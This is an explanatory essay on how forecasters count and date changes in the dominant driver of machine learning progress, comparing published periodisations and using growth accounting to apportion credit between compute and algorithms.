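# Counting and dating driver transitions in machine learning history

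## What a driver transition is and why forecasters count them

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs work out rules from data instead of following rules people wrote. The driver of progress in a given period is the technique, input or source of training signal that gets the credit for most of that progress. A driver is dominant when it passes a stated threshold, such as accounting for more than half of new systems or of top results on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems. A driver transition happens when one dominant driver replaces another. For example, statistical learning replaced hand-written rules, and large-scale pretraining later replaced training a separate system for each task.

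Forecasters count these transitions because many of their forecasts extend a past trend into the future. The trend will continue only if its driver continues or an equally productive one takes over in time, so forecasters want to know how often the driver has stopped or changed.

### Why a trend needs a stable driver

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system, is the easiest quantity to extrapolate because it has grown steadily. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by 64. The same paper combines better hardware, larger investment in hardware and more efficient algorithms into a single growth rate for "effective compute", which it puts at about tenfold a year. The combined rate holds only while all three factors keep growing,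 and it doesn't show how compute turns into capabilities, which is where a change of technique would matter most.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, extrapolated AI capabilities directly. They put the results of 38 benchmarks on one scale and found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. Extending that trend for three years adds 1.65 units by October 2028, roughly three times the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. For example, a trend line drawn at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) arrived just then. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. They chose the date to be about as unfavourable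 as possible, so the small error suggests that a forecast can stay fairly accurate through a change of driver, at least for a year.

Why it might survive is easier to see from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They re-examined a well-known trend from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's measure is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ge and his co-authors suggest that such a curve may be several curves multiplied together. Each technology follows an S-shape: it improves fast when it is new and then levels off. If the technologies multiply each other's effects, total capability at time x looks like this:

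f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα)

Here σ is the S-shaped curve, k is the number of technologies and α is the gap between them. Early on, all k factors are growing and f grows roughly as e^(kx). Once j of them have levelled off, only k − j still contribute to growth, so it slows. After the last one levels off, f barely changes. To keep the growth rate up, new technologies have to be added to the product as old ones level off.

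On this view, extending METR's smooth line amounts to predicting that breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues think this prediction is reasonable because breakthroughs have been common in the past decade, but they see no guarantee that they will continue. The argument does not depend on their own estimate of when progress levels off, which they fitted to fifteen models, the newest from November 2025.

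*New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from much the same picture as Ge and his co-authors but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that new paradigms have let progress from scaling continue after an older approach stopped turning scale into results. On this view, the next paradigm will most likely begin wherever large language models stop working and continue at the same rate, so extrapolating from current models is still the best method. The two sides disagree about whether the next driver will arrive on time, and the historical frequency of transitions is some evidence about that.

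The essay also needs the frequency to assess an argument made by some sceptics, who hold that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most human work) requires a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. That conclusion depends on how long new paradigms take to appear. The essay estimates this by applying Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something's expected remaining life is about as long as its life so far, to the years since the last few breakthroughs. The estimate therefore depends on which breakthroughs are counted.

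### Base rates and reference classes

These arguments require a base rate, which ryanbeck111's *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?* defines as how common a trait is in a group, or how often an event has occurred over a period. Experienced forecasters tend to start from the base rate and then adjust for whatever is special about the case.

A base rate depends heavily on how someone defines the event. For example, the Office of Rail and Road's *Passenger rail performance* (2026) gives figures for how often trains in Great Britain ran late from January to March 2026 under several rules. Trains reached 68.8% of recorded station stops early or less than a minute behind schedule, so by that rule they were late at 31.2% of stops. If anything under three minutes late counts as punctual, the lateness rate falls to 13.6%. A third measure, which counts whole trains instead of stops, allows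 five or ten minutes at the final destination, depending on the operator, and also fails any train that skips a booked stop. On that measure, 12.9% of trains failed.

The trains were the same in all three cases. The Office of Rail and Road reports that the three-minute punctuality figure fell from 86.4% to 85.0% in the following quarter. That real change was 1.4 percentage points, whereas moving the threshold from one minute to three had raised the figure by 17.6 points. The industry has also been moving from the one-minute measure to the three-minute one, so comparing the old headline figure with the new one would show an improvement that never happened. People can make the same mistake when they compare lists of AI breakthroughs and one list is finer-grained than another.

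A base rate also needs a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate it. The essay *Multitudinous outside views* stresses that "similar events" is ambiguous, so somebody has to choose the class before calculating a rate. *Base Rates and Reference Classes* (2021), a chapter of online forecasting notes, gives an example in which different choices produce different but valid rates. The question, in November 2021, was whether Joe Biden would still be president three years later. Of 58 presidential terms, 49 had run their full length, which gives 84%. Biden had already served 288 days, and excluding the terms that ended sooner raises the figure to 49 out of 53, or 92%. Mortality tables for people of his age gave 85%.

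Some reference classes are badly chosen, though. The same chapter describes an article that gave Donald Trump a 3% chance of winning the 2016 election by putting him in a class of candidates who are good with the media but "could never be president". By definition, nobody in that class can win. The class "breakthroughs as important as deep learning" has a similar weakness, because whoever judges importance can make the class as small as their argument requires.

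The chapter's remedy is to use the simplest class available, or to average over many. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave similar advice in an interview in *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023). When asked whether the class for a new film should be the director's earlier films or other films in the genre, he said there is no single answer. He thought Bent Flyvbjerg, the Oxford specialist on the method, would suggest picking several classes and looking at the statistics of each.

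### The techniques on the lists

Published lists of transitions draw on a fairly small set of techniques. Knowledge-based systems store human expertise as handwritten rules. Hao (2019) explains in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that a useful system needed too many rules, which raised costs and slowed projects down. Machine learning addressed this problem because the program could extract the rules from data.

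Researchers then tried several kinds of machine learning. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked quantities, such as diseases and symptoms, with probabilities attached to the links. A program can use it to estimate how likely a disease is from the symptoms. A support vector machine sorts examples into two groups by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections until the output is good enough. Deep learning means neural networks with many layers, usually trained on large amounts of data with graphics processors.

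The transformer is a neural network design from 2017. It processes each piece of a text using information taken directly from other pieces, and it calculates how much weight to give each one. Most current language models use this design.

Other entries on the lists describe where a network gets its training signal. In self-supervised pretraining, the network learns to predict a missing part of its data, typically the next word of a text. The text supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label anything, and developers can adapt one pretrained network to many tasks. Reinforcement learning trains a network through reward and penalty, which Hao compares to training an animal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly.

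The newest entry is reinforcement learning that trains models to reason at length before answering. The model writes out intermediate steps, and training rewards the attempts that end in a correct answer. Getting models to reason step by step is an older idea, but Ge and colleagues trace explicit training for it to OpenAI's o1, first released as a preview in September 2024.

Some of these techniques are used together. A modern chatbot is a deep neural network and a transformer, and its developers normally train it using self-supervised pretraining and RLHF. Machine learning displaced hand-written rules, but RLHF was added to transformers without displacing them. Whether such an addition counts as a transition depends on the definition.

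### Three choices and the order of the work

The number of transitions depends on what counts as a driver, whether forecasters treat the whole field as one case or each domain separately, and which date they assign to each transition.

Counts of driver transitions probably suffer most from vague definitions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the "key drivers" of progress as the scaling of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency, and credits this scaling with many of the breakthroughs of the last 10 to 15 years. Under such a broad description, the period contains no transitions, because every new technique counts as "algorithmic efficiency". *New Paradigms Won't Save You* instead lists landmark discoveries, including four from 2010 onwards: modern deep learning, the transformer, RLHF, and reasoning at the time of use. Both descriptions are reasonable, but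 a forecaster who takes a number based on one and applies it to a question based on the other will get a meaningless answer. Even a single article can contain more than one count. Hao's describes three major trends in 25 years of papers, and also a different dominant technique in every decade.

Forecasts also depend on definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised, cites a survey of AI experts with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Although the full automation of labour sounds like a similar target, its median date in the same survey was 2116, 69 years later.

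The number of transitions also depends on whether forecasters count them for the whole field or by domain. A domain is a problem area with its own benchmarks and practitioners, such as speech recognition or weather forecasting, and domains do not always change in the same way or at the same time. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found similar growth in training compute for vision and language, with doubling times of 6.0 and 4.8 months, but no consistent trend for systems that play games. They also report evidence that speech recognition researchers turned to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012, before the neural network AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in September 2012, the usual starting point in histories of deep learning. A count for the whole field records one move to deep learning, while a count by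 domain records separate moves in speech and vision, with different dates. Counting by domain also gives forecasters more histories to observe.

A transition can be dated to the first result in which a new driver matched or beat the established approach, to the point when a stated share of researchers or deployed systems had adopted it, or to the point after which it permanently held the top benchmark results. Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 over 2012 as the start of deep learning, partly because of evidence from speech recognition and partly because researchers were already training large models on graphics processors. The choice hardly affects their estimate of compute growth, which is a doubling every 5.6 months from one starting date and every 5.7 months from the other. It matters much more for counting transitions. If the next one on the list is the transformer in 2017, the interval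 is seven years with the earlier date and five with the later one, and errors of that size are unlikely to average out over a short list.

A counter should settle all three choices before collecting any dates, because someone who already knows the dates can unintentionally adjust the rules until the list supports a favourite forecast. The counter first writes down the level of description and the threshold for dominance, then the domains, then the dating rule, and only then searches research papers, benchmark records and measured trends for candidate transitions. Each candidate has to pass the same test, and the counter should keep the rejected ones on file so that others can see why they failed.

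The person counting then sets the exposure window, the span of years in which a transition would have been counted if it had occurred, and calculates the rate from the number of transitions and the length of the window. Repeating the process with another defensible set of choices shows how much the rate changes. It makes sense to use the rate in a forecast only after this check.

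## Published counts and the rates they imply

Several people have counted the big changes in AI's history. A forecaster who used their counts would get an average gap between changes of five to almost thirty years, depending on the list. Much of that spread arises because some lists cover changes in technique, while others cover changes in research fashions, funding or sources of training data.

### Word counts and reigning techniques

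Hao's study uses the most data. Her team at MIT Technology Review downloaded the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, up to 18 November 2018. They tracked how often particular words appeared from year to year.

The biggest shift they found was away from knowledge-based systems, which had fallen out of favor by the early 2000s. Among the 100 most common words, those tied to such systems, including "logic", "constraint" and "rule", fell the most in use. Words tied to machine learning, such as "data", "network" and "performance", rose the most.

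Hao's team also compared the percentage of papers that mentioned each of five kinds of machine learning. The five were neural networks, Bayesian networks, support vector machines, Markov methods (which model sequences of random steps) and evolutionary algorithms (which repeatedly vary candidate solutions and keep the best). All five competed steadily through the 1990s and 2000s. Neural networks took a clear lead after AlexNet, built by Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, won the 2012 ImageNet contest by more than 10 percentage points.

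The last shift was a rise in mentions of reinforcement learning. Hao traces it to October 2015 and the victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, over the world champion. (The opponent that month was in fact the European champion. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the world champion she presumably has in mind, in March 2016.)

If the shifts happened in about 2000, 2012 and 2015, the gaps are twelve and three years, with a mean of 7.5 years. But reinforcement learning, the 2015 shift, hadn't replaced anything by 2018. Hao still describes supervised learning, which trains on labelled examples, as the most commonly used type of machine learning. Without reinforcement learning, the study contains two shifts, twelve years apart.

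Hao cautions that the archive's AI section goes back only to 1993 and that its papers are a fraction of the work done each year. The word counts therefore can't be used to test anything before 1993, which includes half of the article's other count.

That other count is a list of one reigning technique per decade. Hao sets it out in her own words, in a passage built around the views of Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington:

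- late 1950s and 1960s: neural networks
- 1970s: various symbolic approaches, which work with explicit symbols and rules
- 1980s: knowledge-based systems
- 1990s: Bayesian networks
- 2000s: support vector machines
- 2010s: neural networks again

Domingos expected another change in the 2020s. He describes a field in which ideas compete, and occasionally everybody converges on one.

The list doesn't fit the word counts very well. It assigns the 1990s to Bayesian networks and the 2000s to support vector machines, but neither became clearly dominant in the abstracts. It also ends the dominance of knowledge-based systems around 1990, about ten years before the vocabulary changed. Some of that delay may be real, since researchers can keep writing about an approach after its best years. Even so, a forecaster who cites "the MIT Technology Review study" for a change every decade is citing the list,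 which the 16,625 abstracts don't support.

### Six reigns, five switches, four intervals

People often divide by the wrong number when they turn a list like this into a rate. The six reigns in the list are separated by five switches, at roughly 1970, 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, and those switches are separated by four intervals. In general, n reigns contain n − 1 switches and n − 2 complete intervals.

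The five switches span 40 years with four intervals between them, so the mean interval is ten years. Dividing the 40 years by the five switches or the six reigns gives 8 or 6.7 years, which makes transitions look more frequent than they were.

Another calculation divides the whole period, say the sixty years from 1958 to 2018, by the five switches, which gives twelve years per switch. This figure is valid, but it isn't the mean interval between switches, because it includes the years before the first switch and after the last one. The neural networks of the 1960s were already in place when the list began, and those of the 2010s were still in place when Hao published it, so the full length of neither period is known.

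Dividing by the number of switches instead of the number of intervals between them is a fairly harmless mistake with six periods, but on a short list it can halve the average interval. Suppose an author names three periods, with switches in 2020 and 2025. There is one interval of five years, but dividing by the two switches gives 2.5 years. The next switch would then seem due in mid-2027 instead of 2030.

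The ten-year figure has a more basic weakness, even when the division is correct. Assigning one technique to each decade always gives a mean interval of ten years if neighbouring decades get different names. The exact dates of the changes don't affect the result, so the list could look the same if they had come in 1973 and 1988.

### Church's pendulum

Kenneth Church's *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011) also dates changes largely by decade. It describes computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a field that swings between rationalism and empiricism. Rationalists such as Noam Chomsky start from a theory of how language is structured, while empiricists start from the statistics of large amounts of text. Church puts empiricism in the 1950s, rationalism in the 1970s and empiricism again in the 1990s, and he suggests, with a question mark, a return to rationalism in the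 2010s.

Church has good evidence for one of these swings. Two independent surveys of papers at the field's main conference show statistical work taking over, and he cites an analysis of about 16,500 papers that dates the start of the shift to 1988. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (Church and Liberman, 2021) reports that statistical papers went from very few at the conference in 1990 to nearly all a decade later.

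The twenty-year rhythm has much less evidence behind it. Church's chart includes a line fitted to data for the recent shift, but he says the larger oscillation is "drawn to make a point". A reviewer objected that a regular swing would put a peak of rationalism in the 1930s. Church conceded that both camps were prominent then, and that probably nobody could trace a peak every 40 years back to Descartes.

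The peaks Church names are also twenty years apart, and the switches happened somewhere between them. For the earlier switch, away from empiricism, he points to Chomsky's 1957 criticism of word-sequence statistics and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 criticism of neural networks. The interval to 1988 is 31 years from Chomsky's book and 19 from Minsky and Papert's. Church says that interest in empiricism faded in the late 1950s and early 1960s. He has only one complete interval between switches, and dating its start to 1960 makes it 28 years long.

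The predicted return to rationalism didn't come. Church and Liberman write that the next generation did rebel, but with deep neural networks, which they list as a third period of empiricism. They now call the pendulum metaphor unfortunate because different positions often coexist, sometimes in the same person. *The Case for Empiricism (With and Without Statistics)* (Church, 2014) had already made a much looser forecast, that whatever dominates tomorrow probably won't be what is popular today. That may well be right, but it has no date, so we can't calculate a rate from it.

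### DARPA's three waves

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, uses a coarser scheme of three waves: handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning and contextual adaptation. John Launchbury, who directed its Information Innovation Office, presented the scheme in a video that Opus Research's *DARPA's Latest Take on AI Illuminates the Course of Intelligent Assistance* (2017) summarises. DARPA compares systems by how well they perceive, learn, abstract and reason, so the waves are partly a scale of maturity.

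The dates come from slides by Peter Highnam (2018), *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. He dated handcrafted knowledge to the 1960s to 1980s and machine learning to the 1990s to the present, and marked contextual reasoning, the third wave, as "emerging". In the same year DARPA (2018) announced more than $2 billion for new and existing programmes to work towards that wave. The third wave was still a goal, so the scheme records only one transition, around 1990, and no interval between transitions.

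It is also doubtful that one wave replaced another. Arati Prabhakar wrote in *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides from her time as DARPA's director, that the first wave was still advancing and solving hard problems. Highnam (2019) told the US Senate that tax preparation software was a good example of a successful expert system, a type of knowledge-based system. People still used such software long after researchers had moved on. A count based on research publications can therefore include a transition that a count based on deployed software would miss.

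DARPA's second wave, "statistical learning," also combines two changes that other histories separate. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a column on the history of computing in Communications of the ACM, explains that neural networks did not initially drive the move to probabilistic methods and that their revival was a separate development. Because DARPA's label covers both, AlexNet's 2012 win doesn't appear as a transition in its scheme.

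### Summers and winters

Some histories track funding and enthusiasm. The computer scientist Henry Kautz's *The Third AI Summer* (2022) describes three summers separated by two winters, so four changes of season. Church, drawing on Wikipedia, dates the worst times to 1974–80 and 1987–93. Those dates give four turning points over 19 years, with three intervals averaging 6.3 years. Counting only the start of each winter gives one interval of 13 years.

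The number of AI winters depends on how finely one divides them. The Wikipedia list that Church reproduces includes nine setbacks, from the failure of machine translation in 1966 to the disappointments of Japan's fifth-generation computer project in the 1990s. Two of them each concern a single market or programme: the collapse of sales of Lisp machines (computers built for AI programming) in 1987, and the end of new AI spending by the US Strategic Computing Initiative in 1988.

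Funding can affect which technique leads. Church says his colleagues were receptive to statistical methods in the early 1990s partly because these methods promised reliable results during a severe funding winter. Some winters and transitions should therefore fall close together, but they are separate events, and the change that Domingos's list puts around 2000 has no winter near it.

### Eras of data and ages of research

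Two recent schemes cover much shorter periods. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) divides AI into three eras by what systems mainly learn from. In the era of simulation, programs learned by trial and error in games and other closed environments with clear rewards. In the era of human data, developers trained large models on text and examples that people had produced. In the era of experience, systems will learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

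Silver and Sutton's essay gives no years for the boundaries between eras. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* describes the scheme as covering the last ten years and starts the era of human data with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. The start of the simulation era is harder to place because Silver and Sutton's examples include a backgammon program from the early 1990s.

Silver and Sutton describe the transition to experience as imminent and say it may already have begun. Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written and went on to generate a hundred million more, a thousand times as many. Experience had clearly become AlphaProof's larger source of data, but Silver and Sutton don't claim that the same was true of the whole field in April 2025.

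They do suggest a way to measure it. Their timeline plots the share of the field's effort and computing power that goes to reinforcement learning. The curve is only a sketch, but researchers could in principle collect real figures for it and set a threshold.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper and co-founded OpenAI, offered another division in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many ideas to see what worked. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies had a recipe for pretraining and could count on better results from more data and computing power. He said the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers.

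These ages are defined by how people look for improvements, and the technique can stay the same from one to the next. The two switches, in 2020 and 2025, give a single interval of five years. Sutskever added error bars without giving their width, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) interprets them as a few years either way. Even an error of one year either way in each date would allow an interval of anywhere from three to seven years.

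In the same conversation, Sutskever mentioned a different transition, from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton place the start of a new era roughly here, while Sutskever treats it as a change from one type of scaling to another. He also said that companies now use more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, which would put reinforcement learning past a threshold of one half. But his source was what people were saying on Twitter, so anyone dating the transition would need better evidence.

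### The counts side by side

The table puts these lists next to the landmarks from *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a count published in 2026. Dates are approximate where an author gave only a decade or a rough period. The mean interval is calculated over the period from the first completed transition to the last.

| Source | What it counts | Transitions | Window | Implied mean interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
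| Hao, word counts | Topics in paper abstracts | 3 (2000, 2012, 2015) | 1993–2018 | 7.5 years, from 2 intervals |
| Domingos's list in Hao | Reigning technique | 5 (1970, 1980, 1990, 2000, 2010) | Late 1950s–2018 | 10 years, from 4 intervals |
| Church | Outlook of language researchers | 2 (1960, 1988), plus 1 forecast | 1950s–2011 | 28 years, from 1 interval |
| Highnam, DARPA's waves | Broad type of system | 1 (1990), plus 1 hoped for | 1960s–2018 | None |
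| Winters as dated by Church | Funding and interest | 4 (1974, 1980, 1987, 1993) | 1950s–2011 | 6.3 years, from 3 intervals |
| Silver and Sutton | Main source of training data | 1 (2020), plus 1 forecast | About 2015–2025 | None |
| Sutskever, interviewed by Patel | How researchers seek improvements | 2 (2020, 2025) | 2012–2025 | 5 years, from 1 interval |
| *New Paradigms Won't Save You* | Landmark discoveries | 5 with exact years (1967, 2010, 2017, 2022, 2024) | 1950s–2026 | 14.3 years, from 4 intervals; 4.7 years from 2010 on |

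Some of the disagreement is only about the level of description. Domingos's list, for example, can be made coarser without moving any dates. Knowledge-based systems are a symbolic approach, so the 1970s and 1980s could be merged into one reign of hand-written rules. Bayesian networks and support vector machines both learn statistically from data, so the 1990s and 2000s could be merged into one reign of statistical learning. That leaves four reigns, with switches in 1970, 1990 and 2010, and doubles the mean interval to twenty years, the same as Church's rhythm. If the neural networks of the 2010s also count as statistical learning, the only switch left after 1970 is the one around 1990, as in DARPA's scheme.

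Differences in subject matter are harder to reconcile. Finer or coarser labels can't turn a funding winter, or a change in how researchers spend their time, into a change of technique. Changes in inputs are also distinct from changes in technique. The three compute eras of Sevilla and colleagues, for example, are based on the growth of training compute, which can speed up while the technique stays the same.

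Nearly all of these lists end with a transition that the writer thought was under way or about to start. Hao suggested that deep learning could soon be on its way out, Church wrongly expected rationalism to return, and DARPA was funding its third wave. Silver and Sutton, who announced an era of reinforcement learning, are reinforcement learning researchers. Sutskever runs a company, Safe Superintelligence, that he describes as belonging to the age of research. People probably have more reason to divide history into periods when they think a new one is starting. Having such a reason doesn't make them wrong, but the last entry on such a list is usually a forecast, and counting it as history inflates the rate.

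### Which lists could serve as a reference class

Forecasting when the main technique or training signal will next change requires past cases of the same kind of change. This excludes the winters, which are defined by funding and interest, and Sutskever's ages as they stand, although Sutskever names a candidate worth checking in his remark about pretraining and reinforcement learning. Church's pendulum covers one discipline and has one complete interval, so it could supply one well-documented case, the turn to statistics from 1988, for a count by domain.

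DARPA's scheme describes the right kind of event but contains only one. Silver and Sutton's has the same problem, since only the move to human data had been completed when they wrote. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists more landmarks, but most are additions, as RLHF was, so they belong in a class of important discoveries. The average gap between its landmarks is also misleading, because a gap of 43 years, from 1967 to 2010, was followed by gaps of seven, five and two.

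Hao's word counts and Domingos's list come closest. Someone else could collect the data behind the word counts again, and the counts show two shifts that look like real replacements, first to machine learning and then to neural networks. But they measure what researchers wrote about, which may differ from what produced the gains. Domingos's list covers more than twice as many years and names techniques throughout, so it is the best available source of candidates. But its ten-year interval comes from dividing the history into calendar decades, and neither he nor Hao states what share of papers, systems or results a technique needed to reign.

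## Deciding what counts as a driver and when it is dominant

A count that others can repeat needs written definitions of what kind of thing a driver is and how much of the progress it must account for to be dominant.

### Techniques, inputs and training signals

People use "driver" in at least three ways. It can mean a family of techniques, such as support vector machines or transformers. It can mean an input, such as compute, data or better algorithms, whose growth accounts for most of the improvement. Or it can mean the source of the training signal, which is also roughly where developers use their compute, whether for pretraining, reinforcement learning or inference (running a finished model).

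These meanings give different histories of the same years. If drivers are techniques, there was no transition between 2019 and 2026, because the best-known language models of both years are all transformers. If drivers are inputs, compute led until at least 2023, and the public figures after that are too poor to tell. If drivers are training signals, there may have been one transition, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, some time after 2024.

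The best meaning of "driver" depends on the forecast. Someone extending a compute trend needs to know whether compute still produces most of the gains, while someone asking whether another method will displace large language models needs a history of techniques. A count by technique can reach back to the 1950s because papers name their techniques, but a count by input needs long series of comparable test results, which language modelling has only from about 2012.

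### Growth accounting

Growth accounting is a way to find out which input mattered most. Economists use it to split a country's growth into the part that more capital and labour explain and a residual, which they usually put down to better technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the usual version for AI, which treats capability C as the product of training compute T and the quality of the algorithms A:

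C = A · T

Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers calculate it as whatever increase in C the extra compute doesn't explain. Suppose a model from 2020 used 1 unit of compute and a better one from 2023 used 64 units. The calculation then goes like this:

1. Researchers measure how the 2020 design improves as they give it more compute.
2. They work out how much compute the 2020 design would need to match the 2023 model. Say the answer is 512 units.
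3. They divide this by the compute the 2023 model really used. 512 divided by 64 is 8, so the newer algorithms were worth an eightfold increase in compute.
4. They turn these factors into doublings, because factors multiply and doublings add. A 64-fold increase is six doublings and an eightfold increase is three. Compute therefore gets six ninths of the credit, or 67%, and algorithms get 33%.

The last step is easy to forget. Comparing 64 with 8 directly would give compute 89%.

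Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used the same method to explain why training compute has grown since 2018. The speed of the chips rose 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and the length of training runs 1.53-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips contributed about 40% of the growth, longer runs 33% and faster chips 27%. No factor reached half, so there is no dominant driver if dominance requires a majority, but the number of chips is dominant if the largest share is enough.

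### Compute and algorithms in language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied growth accounting to models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted an equation to the results of 231 models on standard text-prediction tests. In the equation, error is lower for models that are larger, trained on more data or published later, and the publication date stands in for better algorithms. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

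At that rate, algorithmic progress from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to increasing compute about 22,000-fold. Actual compute grew about a million-fold, so it accounts for 58% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. Ho and his co-authors also compared pairs of models using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. Larger models and more training data, which together make up compute, accounted for more than half the improvement in all twelve pairs. Their share was 59% between two early designs from 2012 and 2016, and 95% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-2 a year later.

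If a driver is an input, language modelling had the same one throughout this period. But midway through, the transformer replaced the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time, and anyone who counts techniques as drivers would record that as a transition.

Compute and algorithms contributed more evenly to progress in image recognition. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) credited compute with 30% to 55% of the gains and found algorithms about as important. Algorithms mattered more early on and compute more later. This may be a transition from algorithms to compute, but none of the published lists include it.

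"Better algorithms" is a residual in these studies, so it could contain many small improvements or a few big ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions, and measured how much extra compute it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the move from LSTM to transformer, together reduced it by a factor of only 7.9 at small scale.

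They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest score and 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the pattern continues up to the compute budgets of 2023, the advantage becomes 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, the practice of increasing training data as fast as model size, contributes another factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement that Gundlach and his co-authors could reconstruct, again measured in logarithms.

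The 88% figure is less certain than the finding that the advantage grows. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (adjustable connection strengths), and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that an earlier version of the study extrapolated over five orders of magnitude. The two changes still got most of the credit when Gundlach and his co-authors varied the growth of the transformer's advantage by 25% in either direction.

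Their results also depend on which older design they use as the baseline. They considered a series of ever larger transformers that switch on only part of the network for each input. The algorithmic efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at a fixed twofold advantage when measured against an ordinary transformer.

Some of the residual comes from better data rather than better algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of seven published model recipes and seven public collections of text, dating from 2019 to 2025. At their largest scale, better data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They warn against concluding that work on models mattered little, because they think its main value was to make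 very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't measure.

### Why the shares depend on the order

The equation C = A · T assumes that a better algorithm gives the same multiplier at every scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* rejects that assumption because much algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. In the extreme case it considers, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. The two inputs then interact, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

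The earlier example shows the problem. Suppose the new algorithms are worth a factor of eight at 64 units of compute but only two at 1 unit. The total gain is still nine doublings, but the shares now depend on which input arrives first:

| Order | Compute | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 6 doublings (67%) | 3 doublings (33%) |
| Algorithms first | 8 doublings (89%) | 1 doubling (11%) |
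| Average of the two | 7 doublings (78%) | 2 doublings (22%) |

Compute gets the larger share in either order here. But if the new algorithms were worth a factor of 128 at the larger scale, the total would be thirteen doublings, and algorithms would get 54% if counted after compute or 8% if counted before it. The dominant driver would then depend on an arbitrary choice of order. Shapley values avoid that choice by averaging the two shares, but the average hides how far apart they are.

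The same check can be applied to real estimates. Gundlach et al. suggest that algorithmic progress was worth about 20-fold at 10^16 operations of training compute and 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22. Between those two scales, algorithms get 37% of the credit if the increase in compute is counted first and 13% if algorithmic progress is counted first. Compute gets most of the credit in either order, so these figures support calling it the dominant input.

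Improvements can also overlap, so that their combined gain is smaller than their separate gains suggest. Gundlach and his co-authors found a 7.9-fold gain from a combination of changes whose separate gains multiply to 21.7-fold. In Patel and Han's experiment, the separate gains from data and recipes multiply to 44-fold, but the joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years.

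A cautious counter would call an input dominant only if it gets more than half the credit in every order, and would otherwise record that no input was dominant.

### A threshold for techniques

A count by technique avoids this arithmetic but still needs a threshold, and there is one in research on older industries. *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs* (Anderson and Tushman, 1990) proposed that a breakthrough starts a period of competition between variants, which ends when one design becomes dominant and a period of smaller improvements begins. They tested the idea on industries including cement and minicomputers. By their rule, as later researchers usually cite it, a design or narrow range of designs is dominant if it accounts for more than half of new sales or installations for at least four years.

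Both halves of the rule are useful for machine learning because the majority requirement allows at most one of several rival techniques to be dominant at any time, and the minimum duration excludes short-lived fashions. The rule also allows for periods with no dominant technique, such as the one Hao's word counts suggest within machine learning in the 1990s and 2000s.

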